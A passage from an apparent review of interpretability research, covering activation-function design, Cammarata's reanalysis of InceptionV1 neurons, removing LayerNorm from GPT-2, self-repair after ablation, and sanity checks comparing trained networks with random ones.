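$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Here the softmax runs across all the neurons in the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. In a layer of eight neurons, one feature might set a single neuron to 4 and leave the rest at zero, while another sets four neurons to 2 and leaves the rest at zero. Both vectors have length 4, but after SoLU the first has length 3.5 and the second only 0.9. Training a network with this activation function therefore favors giving important features their own neurons.

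The share of readable neurons rose. However, the researchers had also added a LayerNorm after the activation function to recover lost performance, and LayerNorm rescales its input. In the example, both vectors have a length of 2.8 after the LayerNorm. A feature that occurs alone and is spread thinly over many neurons can therefore reach the next layer at full strength, while someone inspecting the neurons before the LayerNorm sees only faint activity. Some of the improvement may have come from features that became harder to see instead of clearer.

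Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This directly addresses the problem of the 25 possible connections, because a researcher has far fewer weights to follow. For simple tasks, the circuits they found were smaller than those in ordinary transformers. The restriction also made the models less capable, which is tolerable in a small model built for study, but probably not in one that a company wants to sell.

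Both experiments show that a network's design affects how readable it is. They are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because finding a design that discourages the mixing of meanings in a neuron does not explain why mixing happens without that design.

### InceptionV1 with better tools and a better design

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata rejects both examples he helped publish in *Zoom In*. He blames the network's architecture and weak tools instead of superposition.

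His main complaint about the tools is about feature visualisation. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press article about the essay, explains the suspected fault, which is that the method takes any shortcut that increases a neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur can appear in the generated image even if the neuron isn't a detector for them. Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that the generated images activated the neuron in much the same way as real photographs. They also examined what suppressed each neuron most strongly, not only what activated it.

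With these changes, the cat-and-car neuron appeared to detect a V shape. According to Leiphone, pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and V-shaped sprays of water from a fireboat all activated it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

Cammarata's account contradicts that of Olah and colleagues, who ruled out a shared property because of the kind of image he now distrusts. Unlike theirs, his predicts that a plain V on a blank background should activate the neuron, and that a round-faced cat should activate it less than a fox does. Tests with artificial images like these made the case for curve detectors convincing. The V shape would also have to explain the furry legs that the original researchers saw.

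The reinterpretation of the car circuit is similar. Leiphone reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Images generated to activate them showed dogs because the training set contains far more dogs than cars. After tracing gradients through the circuit and cutting connections in it, the team concluded that these neurons mark the car signal as "facing forward" before it continues into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination supposed to store the car. This is a more serious objection to superposition than the V shape is. Mixing features saves space only if later layers can recover them, so storing a car this way would have no benefit if none do.

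Better tools can't be the whole explanation, because Cammarata still gets messy late layers when he retrains the original architecture. His figure of 99 to 100 per cent for the last layer comes from the improved architecture. Developers made those improvements to help deep layers learn, and he considers the gain in readability an accident. Leiphone cites ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, as having a similarly readable last layer.

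It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the architecture. Leiphone puts the earlier estimate for InceptionV1's last layer at 5 per cent, but researchers made that estimate with older tools, and the article says newer tools make the original network much more readable. A fair comparison would have the same people judge both networks with the same tools, without knowing which was which. Adding the architectural changes one at a time would show which ones matter.

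Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in a larger one, separate neurons respond to particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons made networks use the same neuron for unrelated things, the smallest versions should have done this most.

This counts against the simple account of superposition, but less clearly against the toy model. In the toy model, a network with too few dimensions can also leave features unrepresented, and does so when they are often active. The features in its basic version are also independent of one another, so there is no broader concept, such as "car", that the network could represent instead. Elhage and colleagues noted that many real features are correlated, and thought that understanding this was essential to understanding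 superposition in practice. Cammarata's small networks may show what happens when a network has too few dimensions for a set of related features.

### Broader concepts or mixtures?

Cammarata himself attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects a narrow pattern starts responding to something related, and then to something related to that. He describes a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Leiphone's image example, a neuron first detects rapeseed flowers, then other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would assume that the network had combined them arbitrarily.

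To check this, he retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find as they developed. He reports that they had come to respond to too many things, but that the additions were reasonably related to what they already responded to. This is better evidence than inspecting the finished network, because the intermediate stages can reveal connections that are no longer visible at the end. But a long enough chain of small steps can link almost anything to anything. It would help to know how often people find an equally convincing chain between two randomly paired meanings.

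How a neuron came to have several meanings affects what a researcher can predict about it. If superposition or a chance collision put two features on the neuron, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If the neuron gained new meanings related to those it already had, the others should be a few steps from the known one, so a researcher knows roughly where to look. In either case, later layers receive only the neuron's current value. If rapeseed and broccoli produce the same activation, neither those layers nor an auditor can distinguish them without information from other neurons.

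Cammarata tested the effect of a neuron shortage most directly. Leiphone reports that he cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information can't bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable, and each covered more than a neuron in the original layer. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a more complicated set.

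However, layer 3b is an early layer, and its neurons were not among the confusing ones. They detect curves and boundaries, which are natural to merge and appear in most photographs. The toy model predicts the most superposition for rare features, such as particular animals or vehicles, which a network detects in later layers. Compressing one of those layers to the same degree would be a harder test.

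There is also evidence for superposition in layer 3b itself. Curves at certain angles activate none of the known curve-detecting neurons there. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the layer where most curve detectors are, with eight times as many dictionary entries as neurons. Some entries responded to artificial curves at the missing angles. If the network detects more kinds of curve than it has curve neurons, it must use combinations of neurons to detect some of them.

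These combinations are not necessarily extra features. A curve halfway between the preferred angles of two detectors may activate both weakly, and an SAE can learn a dictionary entry for that pattern. The entry would be accurate, but the network might be representing the angle as a continuous quantity rather than using a separate feature for each angle.

Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions. The SAE split it mainly into three entries, two for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve entry was an artifact of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve entry weakened and the single-curve entries strengthened, which fits the idea that the neuron combines two features. But the result depends on the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses, so it is weaker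 evidence about the network than removing one of the supposed features would be.

The two researchers draw the line between a concept and a mixture in different places. Cammarata treats a neuron that responds to ten curve angles as representing a broad concept, while Gorton suspected that a neuron responding to two angles represented a mixture. Both judgements are defensible, since "a curve at any angle" is an idea familiar to people and "a curve at one of these two angles" isn't. But the network might use both neurons in the same way.

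Gorton and Cammarata also disagree about what SAEs do. Gorton's examples include a feature for boundaries in general, taken from a neuron that preferred boundaries with fur on one side, and several features for brightness and colour patterns, taken from a single confusing neuron. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found SAE features several times broader than the original neurons. They may disagree because they trained their SAEs differently. Gorton's main experiments, for instance, covered only one of the parallel branches in layer 3b, and later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and doesn't test systematically, so the paper can't show how common either outcome is.

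### Who decides that a neuron is readable?

The percentage of neurons counted as readable depends on the person or program that judges them. Cammarata acknowledges that his figures for language models vary with how weak an activation must be for him to ignore it and with what he counts as one thing. The same applies to images. A judge looking for a single theme in the ResNet50 neuron for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds could note that clocks and locks both have round dials, and with more effort might find a theme that includes the birds.

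Asking people to predict which photographs activate a neuron is a stricter test than asking them to describe those photographs. One person could describe the neuron from half of the photographs that activate it most strongly, and another could use only that description to pick out the other half from a large pile. A vague description would let in too many wrong photographs. If the V-shape account is right, a list such as "cats or cars" would miss the foxes and flames. The test should also include photographs that activate the neuron more weakly, as Gorton did by sampling from ten evenly spaced levels of activation.

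Cammarata calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis, and its critics have raised the same point. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, says Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. That seems too harsh for the vision experiments, which include retrained networks and a squeezed layer, but someone else does need to repeat them.

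Someone outside Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, should repeat the work. The companion paper on language models by Tigges and colleagues isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same company and Cammarata co-wrote it. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. More than product sales may be at stake, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On the other hand, Cammarata is retracting conclusions that made his earlier research well known, which people seldom do lightly. He has also put the retrained InceptionV1 online, where anyone can browse it for neurons that don't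 fit his descriptions.

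## Editing trained networks to remove normalisation and to expose self-repair

Retraining a network to test one design choice produces a new network, whose neurons and attention heads may not match those of the original. Researchers can also edit an existing network by removing an operation or switching off a part. Both kinds of edit have revealed errors in attribution.

### How normalisation disturbs attribution

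Direct logit attribution can misjudge a component's effect when it treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, component A writes (3, 0) to it and component B writes (0, 4). The total is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), so a token whose unembedding vector reads only the second coordinate gets a score of 0.8. (RMSNorm divides by the length times a constant, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Without A, the stream is (0, 4), which has length 4, so the token's score is 1.0. Removing A therefore raises the score by 0.2, even though A wrote nothing to the second coordinate.

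The usual shortcut is to hold the divisor at 5. This works for B, because the score falls from 0.8 to 0 whether or not the divisor is held fixed. For A, it gives an effect of 0/5, or zero. That is the correct value for what A wrote in the token's direction, but it would be wrong to conclude that removing A leaves the score unchanged.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such errors in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual stream, normalised the result again and recorded how much the score of the correct next token changed. The shortcut's average error was 49 per cent of the average effect.

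Normalisation also simplifies interpretation in one way, because the next block responds only to the stream's direction. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same vector. Without normalisation, a neuron that switches on when the second coordinate exceeds 5 would be off for the first vector and on for the second. A forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, argues that removing LayerNorm could therefore make directions harder to interpret. But this applies only to the direction of the whole stream, as the post's author agrees in the comments. A single feature is one of many vectors in the sum, and the others can change how the MLP responds to it even with LayerNorm.

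### Training GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm

If the changing divisor causes the trouble, one remedy is to make it constant. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this to the smallest GPT-2 model with the replacement

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\bar\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma$ over a few prompts. The neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the new version completely.

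Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the model beyond recovery. Heimersheim replaced them one at a time and kept training the model on ordinary text so it could adjust after each step. He started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then replaced those that feed the attention scores, then those that feed the vectors the heads copy, and lastly the final LayerNorm. The first token and end-of-text markers have much larger standard deviations, so he used a separate constant for them until near the end. The process used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one GPU.

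Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models needed an extra training penalty that kept the standard deviation similar across tokens. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) developed a gentler procedure that fades out all the chosen normalisation layers together. They also tested keeping only the final normalisation layer. The table gives each model's loss (lower is better) on held-out web text after fine-tuning.

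| GPT-2 size | With LayerNorm | No LayerNorm (one at a time) | Only the final LayerNorm (faded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 |

Removing normalisation slightly increased the models' loss. Heimersheim roughly estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 is like shrinking a model from 117 to 93 million parameters. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap between the edited and original models. Their largest edited model also failed badly on a few sequences from The Pile, a more varied collection of text. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but those few sequences pushed the mean to 130.

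Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final LayerNorm is the hardest to do without. When it is removed, lengthening the last vector can scale up the logits, which makes the model more confident even though it has learned nothing new. For example, if the right token has a logit of 2 and its only rival a logit of 1, doubling both raises the right token's probability from 73 to 88 per cent. Training therefore keeps lengthening the vector unless an extra penalty holds its length near a target. Keeping the final LayerNorm avoids this problem, but it also keeps direct logit attribution inexact, so the safer edit is less useful for attribution.

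None of this shows that the procedure would work on a current large model. The largest model in these experiments was GPT-2 XL, and Kanavalau and colleagues, who faded out normalisation while training from scratch, used models with at most 30 million parameters.

### What the edit fixed and what it broke

Direct logit attribution became exact in the models without LayerNorm, because with a constant divisor it is the same calculation as the true direct effect. Its error was 58 per cent in a model that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way but with LayerNorm intact, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

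Attribution patching was about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it when tested on GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts about who gave what to whom. This method estimates the result of activation patching from gradients, so researchers don't have to run the model again for every component. Interpretability researchers had often attributed its errors to LayerNorm, but they may instead come from other non-linear steps, such as the softmax in attention and the activation functions in the MLPs. The comparison covers only one task and only residual-stream patches, so LayerNorm could still matter elsewhere.

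The edit also disabled some neurons. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write a large vector that moves all the logits by about the same amount. An equal shift doesn't change the probabilities, but the large vector lengthens the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else and the model becomes less certain. Component A in the example works the same way. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the original model's loss, had less effect after ordinary fine-tuning, and had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Disabling the confidence neurons probably isn't the only reason, and the growth of logits without a final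 normalisation may be another.

In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. But the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 per cent. This fits the evidence from retrained models that attention sinks can persist without massive activations.

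Heimersheim took the small loss in performance as evidence that holding the scale fixed probably doesn't hide important behaviour in ordinary models. That seems too optimistic, because the original model fails completely when its scales are fixed and works again only after training has changed its weights. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do without LayerNorm, not that the original model makes little use of it.

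The same problem limits how well the edited models can stand in for the originals. Someone who studied only the edited GPT-2 Medium would wrongly conclude that, in the released model, neuron 3144 (one of the three confidence neurons) does nothing and the first token is much like any other. Other results carried over, such as the layers and positions where patching had the most effect in GPT-2 Small. It makes sense to look for a mechanism in the simpler model, but a researcher then has to repeat the decisive ablation or patch in the original.

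### Heads that take over

Ablation needs no fine-tuning, but the rest of the network can respond to it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this while studying how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, but ablating all three shrank the gap between the two names' logits by only 5 per cent.

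Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues identified the eight with the most influence after the knockout and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them behave much like name movers, while the others behave differently, for example by attending equally to both names. A researcher who ranked components by ablating them would have ranked the name movers far too low and might have missed the backups.

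The earlier example, in which either of two nodes can switch on an output, has the same structure, and the remedy is again to ablate parts in combination. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a search method. They ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked heads by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. The method also improved circuits in eight other models more than adding random heads did. But researchers have to know the main components before they can use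 it to look for backups.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer raised the logit of the original answer. Often a later attention layer raised it more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest when the replaced output came from a middle layer, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

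### How much of the repair is arithmetic?

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating one head at a time in several model families. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

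Some heads in the last layer of Pythia models were repaired even though no attention or MLP block comes after them. The only thing left to respond is the final LayerNorm. If $S$ is its divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor afterwards, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2 per cent change in the divisor has "repaired" 38 per cent of the head's effect.

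It is uncertain how much of self-repair LayerNorm explains. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of about 30 per cent. They measured LayerNorm's repair as a share of the head's direct effect, but elsewhere they call the figure a share of the self-repair. The two shares can differ a lot. If all mechanisms together restored 60 per cent of a head's direct effect and LayerNorm alone restored 30 per cent, LayerNorm would account for half of the repair. They also capped each token's share at 0 and 100 per cent before averaging, which removes negative values and overcorrections. They treat the number as a rough indication.

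The type of ablation also affects how often the normalisation divisor shrinks. The researchers tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the most effect. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, and on 91 per cent of them when they replaced it with the head's output from unrelated text. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation during the ablation.

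Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons responsible vary between prompts.

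A small ablation effect can therefore have several explanations. If a backup head compensates, the ablated head was producing the effect, and the backup head took over once it was removed. If a neuron was cancelling the head's output, the head's net contribution was small even before the ablation, so arguably ablation measures it correctly and direct logit attribution overstates it. If LayerNorm causes the repair, the other components may be behaving as they did before.

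### Is dropout the cause?

Dropout disables random units during training, which favours networks that learn backups. Wang and colleagues suggested that this explains the backups they found.

Dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair, because McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect in a model that never had any form of dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that there is no reported use of dropout in recent open models such as LLaMA, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Llama-7B. McGrath and colleagues' result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They say that they disproved the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2.

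A direct test would measure self-repair in models that differ only in dropout. The same dropout study trained and released such models, which are versions of Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and dropout rates of 0, 10 and 30 per cent. It compared their abilities, and the models without dropout did best.

It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout would use parameters to survive damage that it never meets in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favour robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that each does it only if the residual stream indicates that it hasn't been done yet. If so, backup heads don't exist to compensate for damage. However, some heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, didn't seem to be repaired, so this idea can't explain every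 case.

### Compensation before anything breaks

Recent measurements suggest that much of the apparent repair is already under way in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat and then jump. What they found was close to a straight line:

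$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is a later unit's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is negative if the unit counteracts the signal. Suppose own is 1.5 and $\gamma$ is −1.5. The unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 1.5 when the signal is removed, so a researcher who compared only those two cases would think that an inactive backup had switched on. In fact the unit was already counteracting the signal in the intact model, but its own contribution cancelled the effect.

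Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. This is good evidence against sudden switching in these units. However, the researchers chose the units because they write words about truth and falsity, and tested them mainly on one task. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. There is still reason for Gong and colleagues' search, because a counterweight whose two parts cancel is just as invisible in the intact model.

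Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked to renormalisation, far less than the earlier 30 per cent. The two figures are compatible because they measure different effects. Ahmad and colleagues looked at how particular units respond to a changed signal in one or two neurons, while the earlier figure is for the removal of whole heads, which probably changes the length of the stream more.

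Whole layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it in some cases led the next layer to write part of it back. The pattern was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers tentatively suggest that dropout discourages this kind of correction, but those models differ from the rest in other ways too. GPT-2 still has backup heads, so self-repair doesn't depend on this pattern.

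Compensation also runs out as researchers remove more heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Each removal slightly reduced how much other heads suppressed the retrieved answer, and by the tenth almost no suppression remained. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), other heads also compensated when the researchers masked the ones in use, but accuracy still fell from 100 per cent to zero once the researchers had masked 20.

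An auditor therefore can't rule out a suspect head just because the harmful behaviour persists after the head is removed. The auditor should freeze the normalisation, repeat the ablation, and then look for other heads whose effect has grown. A head that acts as a backup in the ablated model may never do so in ordinary use, so the auditor also has to check what it does in the intact model.

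## Comparing trained networks with random ones

Researchers can check an interpretability method by running it on a trained network and again after replacing the trained weights with random numbers. The random network serves as a null model, a network known to lack the structure they are looking for. If the method gives equally convincing results on both networks, those results aren't evidence of anything learned. They must come from something the networks share, such as the architecture or the input text, or from the method itself.

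*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Meloux and colleagues, takes its title from a famous 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to track the emotional situations in the photographs, a result that would have looked like a discovery in a living subject. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

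### Attribution maps for image classifiers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this kind of test to attribution maps. They randomised the weights of trained image classifiers one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed while the upper layers were being randomised, even though the network could no longer classify anything.

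Ordinary backpropagation works back from an output to find how much each pixel affects it. At a ReLU neuron, it passes the gradient on only if the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients there, which makes the resulting maps of pixel influence look much cleaner. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's output.

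For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0) and four neurons are active on it, two with weights (1, 1) and two with weights (1, −1). In a random network, the signals coming back from the layers above are as likely to be negative as positive, so suppose each pair of neurons with the same weights receives one signal of +1 and one of −1. Ordinary backpropagation gets (1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals and gets (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch.

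The same thing happens on average with any patch $x$. If a neuron's weights $w$ are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the average weight vector among the active neurons is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid w \cdot x > 0\,] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

which points in the direction of the patch. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small area, can add to the effect, because they send the signal back to the neurons that match the image best. Each neuron in a convolutional network also sees only a small area, so the copy stays sharp. Someone using such a map to debug a classifier would see a clear outline of the object whether the classifier worked or not.

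Later researchers criticised the randomisation test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the results were due to the tasks. If the object is the only thing in the picture with much structure, even a good method may highlight it before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, argued that an accurate map should change only in part when the network is randomised from the top, because the lower layers stay intact and their strongest activations still tend to have the most influence on the output. They added that a method that returned pure noise would do very well on the test, because its maps would look different every time.

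These criticisms make it unwise to rank methods by how much their maps change. There is still a separate mathematical reason to distrust guided backpropagation.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random network with the same architecture. The first had Pythia's initial weights, from before training. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings (the table of vectors that the model looks up for its tokens) and the trained unembedding.

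They also included a control they expected to fail. It used the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

Checking tens of thousands of dictionary entries by hand is impractical, so a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, evaluated them. It wrote a description of each entry from passages that activated it. Then, given passages with some tokens marked, it used the description to judge which markings were correct. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

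For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The paper also gives scores for individual entries, two per sampled layer. The ten entries from layers 0 to 16 average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the random layers with trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Ten entries are too few to measure the gap between the first two, but 0.83 is high for untrained layers. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations also did not clearly separate trained from random networks.

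The scores of trained and random networks don't always overlap. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. SAEs have also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones.

The random and trained models differed more in their entries than in their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activation spread over different tokens. In the random models, entries at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while in the trained model the spread grew in later layers. For example, an entry in layer 16 of a random model responded to the word "record" and scored 0.969. An entry in layer 20 of the trained model responded to the beginnings of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie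 and scored 0.900.

Entries that are easy to describe therefore score higher, though they may be the least interesting ones. In layer 28 of the trained model, the two printed entries scored only 0.713 and 0.625. The score is also a poor check on the SAE. When the researchers trained much smaller SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only four active entries at a time, reconstruction became clearly worse but the interpretability scores stayed about the same.

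### Why random layers give readable features

Language is sparse, in the sense that any given word or topic is absent from most passages. Suppose the activation $x$ is a sum of a few directions $d_j$ out of a large set, with strengths $z_j$ that are mostly zero. After multiplication by any matrix $W$, it becomes

$$Wx = \sum_j z_j \,(W d_j)$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and still mostly zero. An SAE that could find the original directions can usually find the new ones. A transformer's residual stream is also a running sum, so it still contains the vector for "record" after many random layers. The control removes this regularity because "record" no longer has a vector of its own.

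Activation functions complicate the argument, so Heap and colleagues tested it on artificial data. They passed data built from sparse features, and also plain noise, through a small random MLP. Before the MLP, an SAE could reconstruct the sparse data with much less total activation than it needed for the noise. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller. Random layers may therefore add sparsity even when the input has none.

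They don't establish which of the two effects matters more in a random transformer. Either way, finding that activations are sparse sums doesn't show that training caused this.

A random network does carry the word "record" along a consistent direction, and the SAE describes this correctly. But a high score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues make only this point, and say that SAEs on trained models may well find more.

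### Freezing half of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which entries are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each entry adds to the reconstruction. The researchers froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder could learn, but each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

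They ran three tests on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, using SAEs with dictionaries of 73,728 entries. The first measures the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The second, sparse probing, picks the one entry that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. The third, causal editing, copies some entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model's answer for the country Paris is in changes to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

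| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

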